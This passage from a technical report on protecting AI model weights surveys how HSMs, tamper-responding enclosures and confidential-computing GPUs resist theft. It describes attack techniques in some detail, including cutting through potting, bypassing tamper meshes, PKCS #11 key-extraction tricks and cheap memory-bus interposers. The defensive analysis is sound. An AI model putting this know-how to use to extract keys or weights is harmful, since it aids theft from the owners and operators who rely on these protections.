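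The correlations also do not show that stricter evaluation caused the improvement. Companies that pay for a demanding evaluation may already write better code. The matching ignored what each evaluation covered, so some flaws were in parts that no laboratory had examined. The researchers defend this choice because most buyers assume that a certificate covers the whole product. Their example is a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the camera's local network.

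The study also looked at *maintenance updates*, which let a developer make minor changes without a full evaluation. Of 25 updates that followed a published vulnerability, one fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that the feature would stay switched off. Several stated that a flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasons only in a confidential report.

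### What the record leaves open

Most of these attacks are hard to carry out, as defenders of certification can point out. To copy a YubiKey, a thief needs the device, an expert's method, suitable equipment and usually the victim's password. The thief must also repeat the measurement for every account and repackage the device convincingly to keep the owner from noticing. Roche advises people to keep using vulnerable YubiKeys because they still protect well against fake login pages, and prefers a flawed secure element to none. ROCA is the clear exception, because anyone with the victim's public key and some computing power could attack remotely.

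This defence is weaker for model weights. A YubiKey's secret gives a thief access to one person's account, but a key that unlocks a model's weights could be valuable enough to justify years of preparation. The attacker may also be a customer or technician who already has the machine and doesn't need to return it.

A stronger argument for certification is that laboratories find weaknesses before chips are sold, and developers correct them. The reports stay private to protect the industry's secrets, so a chip that failed its first three attempts looks the same in the public record as one that passed immediately. This also means the industry cannot prove that laboratories prevent many serious flaws. If they do, the few flaws that escape are a poor measure of the laboratories' work.

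To find out whether certification makes chips safer, researchers would need to compare certified chips with similar uncertified ones that had been attacked with equal determination. No such comparison group exists, because banks and governments rarely buy uncertified chips for the same purposes and researchers don't choose their targets to make a fair comparison. Some may attack a certified chip because it is widely used and breaking it would be impressive, which would make certified chips look less secure than they are. Others may avoid it because the attack would be expensive and difficult, so weaknesses could go unfound and certified chips would look too secure.

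Even the simplest failure rate is unreliable because it omits flaws that nobody has found yet. The 23 smartcard certificates in the vulnerability database were a little over 1% of all smartcard certificates at the time. EUCLEAK, which Roche published a year later, concerned more than three times as many evaluations. The products had appeared sound for up to 14 years.

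## Hardware security modules and larger tamper-protected boxes

A secure element's defences are built into its chip. A hardware security module (HSM) has separate processors, memories and wiring on a circuit board, so its maker also has to protect the box around them. Unlike a smartcard, an HSM can carry a battery, which lets it detect tampering even when it is unplugged and erase its keys if someone breaks in.

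### How the box protects a key

The outer layer is a metal case or a block of hard resin, called potting, that covers the board. Many designs add a mesh, a long loop of fine conductive track folded back and forth so that a drill will probably cut it. Switches under the lid and sensors for light, temperature, voltage or movement detect other attempts to get in. They send signals to a small tamper processor, which runs on a battery when the main supply is off.

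An HSM can encrypt its stored keys under one master key and keep only the master key in a small battery-backed memory. The tamper processor then only has to erase those few bytes, which takes almost no time and makes the stored keys unreadable.

ENISA's guide for hardware with security boxes describes how attackers get past each layer. A hairdryer softens the glue on a cover or seal. With a knife and plenty of time, an attacker can cut away the potting resin by hand and stop just short of a sensor. The guide calls this "brain surgery" and tells evaluators not to underestimate it. A solvent may dissolve the resin, but if the mesh wire is chemically similar, the solvent destroys the wire too and may set off the alarm. An attacker can also leave the mesh intact and short-circuit its connector, cover a light sensor with black epoxy, or cut the wire to the battery. The guide also lists a tiny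 shaped explosive charge, which disables the tamper processor before it can respond.

### The four FIPS levels

The US standard FIPS 140-3 sets four levels of physical security.

| Level | What the hardware must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with ordinary protective coatings |
| 2 | An opaque case or coating that shows signs of tampering, with seals or pick-resistant locks on any covers |
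| 3 | A strong case or hard coating that an intruder is likely to damage seriously; erasure of keys when someone opens a cover; protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | An envelope that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the keys at once; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; protection against fault injection |

Many commercial HSMs are at Level 3. A Level 3 module with no removable cover can rely on hard resin alone, so someone who drills through the resin may not trigger any erasure. Only Level 4 requires an alarm that covers the whole surface.

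A FIPS laboratory checks a module against a list of requirements, so attacks outside the list can go untested. Crypto4A's *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* describes an HSM in an aluminium housing that meets Level 3 overall and for physical security. The policy marks "non-invasive security" as not applicable. That part of the standard concerns side-channel attacks, such as the electromagnetic measurement that extracted keys from the YubiKey. The module may well resist such attacks, but its Level 3 rating is no evidence that it does.

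The open-ended search for attacks under AVA_VAN.5 covers more than FIPS testing does, but its result depends more on the evaluator's skill and time. A FIPS result is easier to reproduce because two laboratories that apply the same hardness test to the same resin should agree.

### Scoring attacks on boxes

The European certification scheme puts HSMs, payment terminals and tachographs in a separate technical domain called "hardware devices with security boxes". CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2026), a presentation of a draft standard under the Cyber Resilience Act, defines the category as devices with several discrete components inside an envelope that provides tamper evidence, resistance or response. The definition excludes empty envelopes and cases that only protect against the weather.

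The domain has its own table of attack points, which the European Commission made binding in the same regulation as the smartcard table. The figures below are the maximum points for each factor, first in identification and then in exploitation.

| Factor | Smartcards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 + 10 | 5 + 7 |
| Expertise | 7 + 6 | 5 + 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 9 + 5 | 3 + 4 |
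| Samples | 3 + 6 | 20 + 20 |
| Equipment | 7 + 8 | 7 + 8 |
| Open samples | 9 + 0 | No such factor |
| Window of opportunity | No such factor | 4 + 5 |
| **Score needed for "high"** | **31** | **35** |

Secrecy adds far fewer points to a box's rating than to a card's, but the need for samples can add far more, because HSMs are expensive and hard to obtain. A sample without final firmware is worth 1 point, a functional one 2, and one that works in its real setting 4. The evaluator multiplies these points by a factor that rises from 1 for one device to 5 for more than ten. The maximum of 20 points is rare. ENISA expects most attacks on payment terminals to need only one or two samples to devise and one to repeat.

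Time is measured in hours of labour. A month of work is 180 hours, and a computer running unattended counts for a third of the hours it runs. The table classes equipment mostly by type. It counts a focused ion beam as specialised, whereas the card scale counts the best ones as bespoke because of their price.

The window of opportunity, which the smartcard table omits, matters most for model weights. Suppose an expert spends three weeks working out how to mill through an HSM's potting and bypass its mesh, using restricted documents, two functional samples, a milling machine and an X-ray machine. Another expert then needs a week with a working HSM. The milling and X-ray machines together count as bespoke equipment because they are clearly different and serve separate steps.

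| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 | 0 |
| Samples | 3 | 4 |
| Equipment | 5 | 6 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **21** |

The sum is 36, so this attack would not stop the HSM from passing AVA_VAN.5. But the sum includes 5 points for opportunity, because someone might catch the attacker during that week. If the HSM is on a customer's premises and the customer is the attacker, those points don't apply, so the total falls to 31 and the HSM fails.

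The main European profile for HSMs, EN 419221-5, covers devices used by companies that issue legally recognised electronic signatures. ANSSI (2020) extended the profile's certificate to the version published as a European standard. The profile requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the same vulnerability grade as a bank card's chip. ENISA's *Hardware assessment in EN 419221-5 (HSM PP)* (2025) says that the profile refines its physical tampering requirements towards ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard behind FIPS 140-3. The evaluation therefore combines an open search for attacks with a list of physical requirements. The profile also assumes that the HSM is in a protected environment where only authorised administrators can reach it. This assumption is reasonable for a signature company's own server room, but it rules out the threat of a customer stealing a model from a machine in their own building.

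### What an HSM can do for weights

An HSM can protect a file of any size by protecting the key to it:

1. The model's owner generates a random 32-byte *data key* and encrypts the weights with it. The encrypted file can then sit on ordinary disks.
2. The HSM encrypts, or *wraps*, the data key under a wrapping key that never leaves the HSM. The usual AES method produces 40 bytes, which the owner stores beside the file.
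3. A machine that needs to run the model sends the 40 bytes to the HSM and asks it to unwrap them.
4. The HSM, or key-management software in front of it, checks the request against a policy. The policy may demand approval from two administrators or an attestation from the machine.
5. If the request passes, the HSM unwraps the data key and sends it to the machine over an encrypted connection.
6. The machine decrypts the weights into its own memory and runs the model.

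Encrypting model weights with an HSM works much like database encryption, which CEN-CENELEC lists among the common uses of HSMs. Someone who steals an encrypted database cannot attack it offline without continued access to the HSM, and the same is true of encrypted weights. But once the HSM has released the data key to a machine, it can only reject later requests. It cannot take back the key or control what happens to the plaintext weights, whose protection then depends entirely on the machine that runs the model.

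If the policy check runs on an ordinary server, an intruder who controls that server can skip it and send requests straight to the HSM. A check inside the HSM is safer, but careless permissions can still defeat it. *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!* (Bédrune and Campana, 2019) describes a classic attack on PKCS #11, the standard set of commands that many HSMs accept. If a key has permission both to wrap (encrypt) other keys and to decrypt data, an attacker can ask the HSM to wrap a secret key with it and then decrypt the result as if it were ordinary data. The HSM returns the secret key in plaintext, even though that key's settings forbid anyone to read it.

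Another attack uses a command that makes a new key from some of the bits of an old one. The attacker cuts a 256-bit key into 16 pieces of 16 bits, has the HSM sign a message with each piece, and tries all 65,536 possible values for each. That takes about a million guesses in total, which is trivial for a laptop. The cryptocurrency exchange Gemini reported this weakness in SafeNet's Luna HSMs twelve years after a researcher presented a similar attack on the standard. SafeNet then disabled the dangerous commands by default.

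### Why it cannot run the model

A conventional HSM is much too small to hold the weights and run the model itself. The one Bédrune and Campana examined stores all its permanent data in 64 megabytes of flash memory. A terabyte of weights is more than 15,000 times as large. Crypto4A's module uses a single embedded processor. The companion board that connects it to a network typically has 16 gigabytes of memory, but this board is outside the protected housing.

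Streaming the weights through the HSM a little at a time would not help. A model that uses all its parameters for every token has to read the whole terabyte to generate each token, although one read can serve many users. Crypto4A's companion board has gigabit network ports, and sending a terabyte through one of them takes more than two hours.

Power and heat are the other obstacles. An expansion card can draw at most 75 watts from a standard slot, while a large AI accelerator uses around a kilowatt. Potting conducts heat poorly, so a module sealed in it must release its heat through a metal plate on one side. That is enough cooling for a small processor that signs and decrypts keys. A box that could run a large model would need accelerators and a much larger cooling system, and would be closer to the new device that RAND called for than to any HSM on sale.

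### A certified HSM taken over through its software

Bédrune and Campana studied an HSM certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. They worked for Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. In a few weeks they found several ways for an attacker without a password to take complete control of the device. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities.

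The HSM's physical protection seems to have been sensible. Epoxy covered the components, and the HSM encrypted sensitive values in its flash memory under a key held in a separate memory. If sensors detected that someone had moved or opened the HSM, it erased that key. But the running software could decrypt any stored secret without a password from the secret's owner. One key protected every user's secrets, so an attacker who could run code in one user's area could read everyone's.

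The device ran a version of Linux from March 2009, and some of its other code appeared to be more than ten years old. The manufacturer signed its firmware but did not encrypt it, so the researchers could study it. They also installed analysis tools on their test device using the manufacturer's development kit, which lets an administrator add functions.

CERT-EU (2019) outlined how the researchers gained control of the HSM by calling its PKCS #11 driver from the host computer. They then overrode its access control, used another flaw to load firmware without a valid signature, and added a module that copied out all the secrets. The altered firmware survived later updates, so installing the manufacturer's fix would not remove it from an HSM that was already compromised. Gemalto confirmed that the affected product was the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2 and patched the flaws.

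The attack didn't trigger the tamper sensors because nobody touched the box. Level 3 covered the strength of the enclosure and the correct use of approved algorithms, but didn't require the laboratory to spend weeks trying to break the command software. Bédrune and Campana concluded that such standards did not seem to take enough account of software attacks.

An AVA_VAN.5 evaluation should have caught at least some of these flaws, since the evaluator reads the source code and looks for this kind of mistake. On the security-boxes table, the attack would score about 16 points, with 8 for devising it using one functional sample and standard equipment and 8 for repeating it on a working HSM. It would score 18 if devising it took more than 180 hours. Either total is about half of the 35 needed. The estimate is rough, partly because ENISA's guide still has no advice on rating software attacks,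 which ENISA promises for a later version.

For an owner of weights, this kind of break is worse than the loss of one data key, because the thief would get the wrapping key and could decrypt every model file it protects, including any encrypted copies stolen earlier.

### A box around a server or rack

Because an HSM has to release the data key, several proposals would also put the machine that runs the model inside a tamper-protected enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), part of a proposal for accelerators that enforce rules on their own use, considers enclosing a single chip, an accelerator board, a tray of accelerators, or a whole rack. It suggests adapting techniques from existing secure hardware, if engineers can make them fit the shape of accelerators and handle the heat.

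If each accelerator has its own enclosure, data passing between accelerators leaves the protected area and needs encryption. A rack-sized enclosure also covers those connections, but its surface is about 9 square metres, some 250 times that of a small expansion card. Its sensors therefore have to detect a much smaller relative change when someone drills a one-millimetre hole, and it has more seams, doors and cables to protect.

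A server with eight large accelerators gives off 10 kilowatts or more of heat. Fans can remove 10 kilowatts with air that warms by 10°C, but they have to move about 0.8 cubic metres a second through openings that could also admit a probe. Water that warms by the same amount needs to flow at only about 14 litres a minute, which two narrow pipes can carry. Liquid cooling therefore makes a closed box much more plausible, though the designer still has to protect the places where pipes and cables pass through the wall.

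An HSM can go for years without being opened, and a faulty one is cheap enough to replace. A rack of accelerators costs too much to replace whenever a part fails. If it contains 72 accelerators and each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the operator should expect three or four failures a year, and the chance of a year without any is below 3%. The enclosure can include spares, but someone will eventually have to open it. The weights and keys should be erased before then, and a person the owner trusts has to inspect the machine before it is sealed again, because a technician could leave a probe inside during an authorised repair.

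A sensitive enclosure may raise a false alarm because of vibration, a failed fan or a weak battery. If each of 1,000 enclosures raises one false alarm in ten years, the operator has about two a week. An attacker can also trigger alarms to interrupt the service or to persuade staff to make the sensors less sensitive.

These numbers are a reason to destroy the keys but leave the machine intact. The owner has other copies of the weights, so after a false alarm a technician can inspect the enclosure and the owner can reload the model. Loading a terabyte over a ten-gigabit connection takes about a quarter of an hour. Permanently disabling the accelerators makes more sense if the aim is to stop someone from using the hardware itself, which is a concern in the flexible-guarantees proposal, but a false alarm could then cost millions of dollars.

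Erasing the data key isn't enough while the model is running, because the accelerators' memory already contains the decrypted weights. The enclosure has to wipe that memory as well. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory that can write 8 terabytes a second needs at least 24 milliseconds to overwrite it all, and needs power throughout. If the accelerator keeps its memory encrypted under a key on the chip, it can erase that key instead, which is much faster. It should also erase the key it uses to sign attestations, so that nobody can pass off an opened machine as an intact one.

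A different design needs no battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring *physical unclonable functions*, which derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences in an object, here the enclosure. When the machine starts, it measures the enclosure and computes the key from them. If someone drilled a hole while the power was off, the measurements change and the machine computes the wrong key. After start-up, the machine can keep measuring to detect new intrusions.

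A hole is hard to distinguish from ordinary change. Measurements drift with temperature and age, so the calculation has to tolerate small errors, and a careful attacker may be able to stay within that tolerance. Holes are probably harder to detect in a larger enclosure. Every authorised repair also changes the enclosure, so the owner has to set up a new key afterwards.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers enclosures that only show evidence of tampering. They are simpler and cause no false shutdowns, but they suit cases where inspectors visit and misuse doesn't have to be stopped immediately. An inspector would find a broken seal only after the weights had been stolen, which is too late to protect them.

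The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted weights, and for shielded racks built to a US National Security Agency specification. The shielding blocks radio emissions that might reveal data, but it does not by itself erase a key when someone opens the rack door. The draft advises AI companies to approach accelerator makers while new chips are at the architecture stage, because hardware security features take years to develop.

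Public work on tamper-responding enclosures for AI servers in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been proposals like these. HSM makers have shown that a small sealed box can erase its keys, but they have only had to cool a small processor and have seldom needed to open the box.

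## How enclaves and confidential-computing GPUs unlock weights

AI companies can already buy processors with built-in protection, though it is weaker than a sealed box. The model's owner uses attestation to decide whether to give the key to the weights to a machine that someone else runs.

To provide this protection, NVIDIA's GPUs need an enclave in the server's CPU called a *confidential virtual machine*, a virtual computer with its own operating system. The CPU encrypts this virtual machine's memory so that the *hypervisor*, the software the server's operator uses to run virtual machines, cannot read it. AMD sells the technology as SEV-SNP and Intel sells it as TDX.

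### Loading a model, step by step

The operator starts the confidential virtual machine. Its software contains no secrets yet, so the operator may read it. The CPU records a hash of the software as it enters memory, so that someone else can later check whether it was the right software. This record is incomplete, according to ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), because the host can afterwards add memory pages that the CPU does not measure. The measured code therefore has to check any code added later before running it.

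The GPU boots through a chain of small internal processors. At each stage, one component checks NVIDIA's signature on the next component's firmware before letting it run.

When NVIDIA's driver loads inside the virtual machine, it opens a session with the GPU. The two use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to compute a shared secret over a connection that the operator can monitor. They then derive separate keys from that secret for different kinds of traffic. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists 44 such keys for the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. The exchange alone does not establish who is at the other end, so the driver also needs the GPU's certificate, which can be traced to NVIDIA.

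Both processors then produce signed reports. The CPU's report contains the hash of the starting software, the processor model and the firmware version. The GPU's report contains 64 records with hashes of its firmware and settings, and a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The GPU signs with an attestation key that it derives at each full reset, and it certifies that key with an identity key burned into the chip. NVIDIA destroys its own copies of the private identity key during manufacture, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023).

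NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the next steps. Software in the virtual machine sends the reports to a *key broker*, a service that decides whether to release the key. The broker passes them to a verifier, which checks the signatures and compares the hashes with reference values. If both checks pass, the broker returns a token that the virtual machine exchanges for the key.

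In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the signed report also contains a newly generated public key. The key service uses that public key to encrypt the weights' decryption key, so an operator who intercepts the reply cannot read it.

The virtual machine now decrypts the weights in its own memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, so the virtual machine re-encrypts the weights under a session key and places them in a *staging buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory, where it can run the model.

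| Step | What vouches for it | Who must be trusted | What a compromise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the virtual machine | A hash recorded by the CPU | The CPU maker and the suppliers of the start-up software | Malicious code inside the boundary |
| Start the GPU | NVIDIA's firmware signature | NVIDIA | Malicious firmware that the GPU accepts |
| Open the session | The GPU's certificate | NVIDIA and the driver in the virtual machine | An impostor that reads the traffic |
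| Report | The attestation keys of the CPU and GPU | AMD or Intel, and NVIDIA | Forged reports from an unprotected machine |
| Compare with reference values | The publisher's signature on the values | The publisher and the verifier | Approval of software that should fail |
| Release the key | The broker's policy | Everyone who can change that policy | Release of the key to a thief |
| Decrypt and run the model | No new signature | The CPU and GPU makers, and the authors of the software inside | Weights leaking through a flaw or a hidden function |

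A thief needs to succeed at only one of these steps. The owner can limit the damage from a leaked CPU key by accepting only machines on an approved list, since the CPU's report includes an identifier for the chip. NVIDIA can also revoke a GPU's certificate, but that doesn't help if the thief has already used a forged report to get the weights.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs a verification service. A successful attestation shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approved, but not that anyone outside NVIDIA has examined that firmware. A smartcard manufacturer, by contrast, has to satisfy a laboratory and a certification body.

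### Who controls the key

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a reference design for this kind of system, not a description of how Anthropic runs its own models. Much of it concerns the service that holds the decryption key, which can be in three places:

- A cloud provider's key service is the easiest to use, because some of these services can already check enclave reports. But an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching an enclave.
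- A server run by the model's owner avoids dependence on the cloud account. The owner then has to build a secure key service, connect it over an outside network and write code that checks the reports correctly.
- A key service inside the enclave never lets the key leave the protected boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this option. It is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when they shut down.

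An HSM could protect the key in the second option, but in October 2025 ANSSI knew of none on the market that could check an enclave's report itself. Software outside the HSM would have to check the report, and an intruder could bypass that check.

The owner also has to keep the list of approved software up to date. Suppose a flaw is found in version 3 of the enclave program and the owner releases version 4. A thief can still start version 3 on genuine hardware and obtain a valid report. If the policy still accepts version 3, the thief receives the key and can use the flaw to extract the weights. The policy must also reject enclaves running in debugging mode, which lets the operator look inside them.

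Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load a model. This seems a practical precaution for a model that stays loaded for weeks, although after an unexpected restart someone would have to reconnect the service before the model could load again.

They also recommend letting every party inspect the enclave program's source code. Publishing the code need not reveal anything about the weights, because the program can be a general loader that contains no secrets and works with many models. To confirm that the running program matches the published code, each party can build it independently and compare the results, provided the build process always produces exactly the same file from the same code.

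The design does not cover the connections between accelerators. A large model needs many accelerators, so the owner has to secure those connections separately.

### Encryption and isolation

On an H100, confidential computing protects the weights with encryption in some parts of the system and only by blocking access in others.

| Location | Protection |
|---|---|
| Host memory | The CPU encrypts it with a separate key for each virtual machine |
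| Link between CPU and GPU | The sender encrypts the data before it enters the staging buffer |
| Links between GPUs | No encryption |
| The GPU's own memory | Access controls, without encryption |

The GPU's main memory consists of chips in the same package as the processor. In confidential mode, the weights are stored as plaintext in a protected region, which can take up about 90% of this memory and which a firewall stops the host from reading. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA considers it impractical to open the package and probe the connections inside. NVIDIA describes workloads on its confidential GPUs as "memory-encrypted", but with the H100 only the host's memory is encrypted.

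Since the weights stay in plaintext, the GPU has to erase them before someone else uses it. A reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

The unencrypted links between GPUs matter because one H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. If 90% of that memory is protected, a terabyte of weights needs at least 14 GPUs. The first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine, which ruled out the largest models. A later mode supports several GPUs, but it encrypts only their traffic with the CPU. GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results during inference, though some software also sends weights over these links when it distributes a model across GPUs.

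NVIDIA planned to add encryption between GPUs in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) still described this as expected. It also noted that, as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, both Hopper and Blackwell used staging buffers for traffic with the CPU. Staging buffers require programmers to identify every piece of data that needs encryption, and programmers can miss some. Both companies that make the CPUs are working with NVIDIA on a replacement, *trusted I/O*, in which the GPU reads the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link. Linux received its first support for trusted I/O in February 2026.

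NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin, is in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. VentureBeat reports that its NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every bus, including the links between GPUs. This would close the largest gap in the Hopper design. The memory inside each GPU package may still be unencrypted, however, so anyone relying on the rack to protect weights would need to ask NVIDIA about both the links and the memory.

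A rack also makes attestation harder, because the owner has to check all 108 processors and the switches between them. A session at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) presented it as a challenge to attest all these parts as one trusted system. If the owner's software accepts one fake or badly configured GPU, that GPU could receive part of the model.

### What outsiders could examine

NVIDIA has published little about how its confidential mode works, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed it from NVIDIA's patents and presentations and from experiments on H100s in a server with AMD processors. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepted calls to an encryption library and read the shared memory as a hostile operator could.

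One experiment tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations through which a host manages the chip. The researchers read all 4.2 million addresses in the registers' range. In normal mode, 7.94% returned something other than zero or an error, compared with only 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, in confidential mode. The firewall therefore hides nearly everything, but outsiders do not know what most of the remaining registers do. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

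They also found that the driver encrypted the contents of the commands it sends to the GPU through shared memory, but not where each command was stored or which one came next. An attacker could find this information by searching memory for a page whose first number is the page's own address, because the table of addresses begins that way. The attacker can then use the unencrypted fields to follow the driver's activity and infer the types of some commands.

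Larger transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor also took noticeably longer, so someone who timed them could estimate their size. The signal that the GPU had finished erasing memory was not protected against tampering.

None of these findings exposed weights, but one lets an attacker alter unprotected pointers in one of the command queues and try to redirect the GPU to other commands. The GPU checks signatures on the commands themselves, so the 2025 study treated this as a denial of service, which confidential computing does not try to prevent. In the 2026 paper, the team took it more seriously, called it a partial loss of integrity, and recommended encrypting the pointers too.

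The researchers could not inspect how programs send weights to the GPU, the path that matters most for a model's owner. Programs do this through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on its chips, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. The researchers saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and inferred that it uses them to protect weights, program code and commands, but they marked the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They also could not see how some of the GPU's security processors start one another, and NVIDIA's publications are inconsistent about which of these processors produces the attestation report.

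A laboratory evaluating a smartcard at AVA_VAN.5 would have the complete design and could ask the manufacturer about such contradictions. Gu and colleagues had neither advantage, so their failure to extract weights is only modest evidence that a better-informed attacker would also fail. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

### What the vendors promise

According to Nertney, the attacks on the H100 that NVIDIA tries to stop include software attacks, the replay of old messages and "basic physical attacks". In a basic physical attack, someone fits an *interposer*, a device that sits between two components and records the signals, on the link to the GPU or on the host's memory. NVIDIA does not try to stop "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service.

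NVIDIA promises to protect host memory against a memory interposer, but that protection depends on the CPU, which does the encryption. ANSSI states that the CPU makers explicitly place physical attacks, including interposers, outside the scope of their products. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, exploited this weakness.

The CPU makers also leave out some attacks that need no physical access. A hostile operator can infer secrets from which memory pages a program uses or how it affects the processor's cache. According to ANSSI, vendors do not claim to mitigate several of these techniques.

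Other attacks on the CPU's enclave have worked even though the vendors try to prevent them. Researchers have used unexpected interrupts from the hypervisor to change what a program in a confidential virtual machine does. Others have found ways to run an enclave one instruction at a time and observe each step. Patches can fix some of these flaws, but others need new hardware. An attestation report includes the firmware version so that the owner can refuse an unpatched machine.

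These weaknesses affect the GPU too, because the virtual machine holds the weights before the GPU receives them and has full authority to configure the GPU. If an attacker takes control of the virtual machine, the GPU's firewall no longer protects the weights, so their security depends on both the CPU and the GPU.

### Removing the CPU from the trusted parts

Ascend-CC, a design that Huawei researchers published in 2024, avoids this dependence. It uses a separate AI accelerator and requires no trust in the host system. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that perform the model's calculations, and only the accelerator decrypts them. The design keeps the host's software out of the memory that a confidential task uses. The accelerator also attests to the task so that the owner can detect a changed model. The researchers tested the design with Meta's Llama 2 and Llama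 3 and reported little loss of speed.

This matches one of the options that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, in which the host only routes encrypted data. An attacker who compromised the CPU's memory or attestation key would then gain nothing, and the owner would have to trust one processor maker instead of two. The accelerator would have to do more itself, including checking policies and communicating securely with the key service. The owner would also rely more on the accelerator's firmware, and the weights in the accelerator's memory would still need protection from physical attack.

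NVIDIA's current products use two enclaves, probably in part because this lets existing programs run unchanged. Those programs prepare data on the CPU and send it to the GPU, so a design without a trusted CPU would require moving or rewriting some of that work.

### Proprietary models on customers' machines

NVIDIA's design for running proprietary models on a customer's premises also uses the two-enclave arrangement. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a tested combination of hardware and software for banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations that want a proprietary model but cannot send their data to an outside service. Each program runs in a small confidential virtual machine, which companies can manage with Kubernetes, the usual software for running programs on groups of servers.

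The design does not protect against flaws in the program that runs the model, and the customer can switch the machine off at any time. NVIDIA names no customer that uses it for a proprietary model. Tech Edition lists eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud, but their adoption does not show that model owners rely on it to keep weights from the operator. The technology is on sale, but it is unclear how many valuable models depend on it.

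ANSSI advises against relying on confidential computing for protection from an untrusted cloud provider. The agency considers it a useful additional layer that makes attacks harder, especially attacks by other customers on the same machine, but concludes that it is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. ANSSI tells users who distrust their cloud provider to choose another provider or use their own hardware.

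ANSSI wrote this for companies that put their data in someone else's cloud. If the customer is the potentially hostile administrator, the model's owner cannot move the model to its own hardware without giving up the arrangement. An owner who followed ANSSI's advice would send weights only to customers it already trusted for other reasons, such as a contract, a long relationship or the right to inspect the site.

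Complete attestation is also difficult. ANSSI found that no cloud provider let users check the entire start-up sequence of a confidential virtual machine. Providers often add their own firmware, which users cannot replace and sometimes cannot even read. A rogue administrator could insert code at a step that users cannot check. A company that controls the whole server can close these gaps, but it needs considerable expertise. In NVIDIA's design, the model owner would have to make sure that the customer's server starts only software the owner has approved.

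### Certification

According to ANSSI, no Common Criteria laboratory had evaluated the confidential-computing platforms of AMD, Intel or Arm as of 1 October 2025. There was also no Protection Profile for *secure remote execution*, the ability to run code on someone else's machine and check remotely that it is running unaltered. ANSSI, itself a certification body, had certified several trusted execution environments (TEEs), but none had this ability. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise a "certified TEE" that has never been tested for protecting weights on a remote server.

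ANSSI's statement covers CPUs, so NVIDIA's GPUs would need a separate evaluation. Until a suitable profile exists, a manufacturer seeking a certificate can leave physical attacks out of its Security Target. A FIPS 140-3 certificate would cover even less, because that standard applies to the component that encrypts and signs, not to the isolation between a virtual machine and its operator.

Independent specialists have examined parts of the technology without issuing certificates. Google reviewed AMD's security processor in 2022 and Intel's TDX in 2023, and Gu and colleagues cite both reviews among the work that uncovered flaws in these products. The security company NCC Group reviewed Amazon's Nitro system in 2023, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite its report as outside verification of Amazon's claim that its staff cannot access customers' data. In August 2025 another security company,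 Trail of Bits, published an assessment of the system WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI. ANSSI recommends that assessment as a source of realistic attacks to consider.

Several of these reports are public, unlike a smartcard laboratory's technical report, so a model's owner can learn more from them about what went wrong and how the company responded. But each reviewer chose a different scope, and no one is required to repeat the review when the firmware changes. The reviews also give no common grade like AVA_VAN.5, so a buyer cannot use them to compare how hard it would be to extract the weights from two competing products.

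## Physical attacks on enclaves, scored on the smartcard scale

In autumn 2025, researchers published three cheap physical attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. The manufacturers replied that they do not claim their products withstand such attacks. A card chip manufacturer could not give that answer, because the Protection Profile for card chips requires resistance to physical attack. ENISA's scoring table allows an estimate of how the server processors would have fared under the same rules.

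### Three attacks on the memory bus

All three attacks use an interposer that sits between a memory module and its slot on the server's motherboard. Everything the processor stores in that module passes through the interposer in encrypted form.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
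| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
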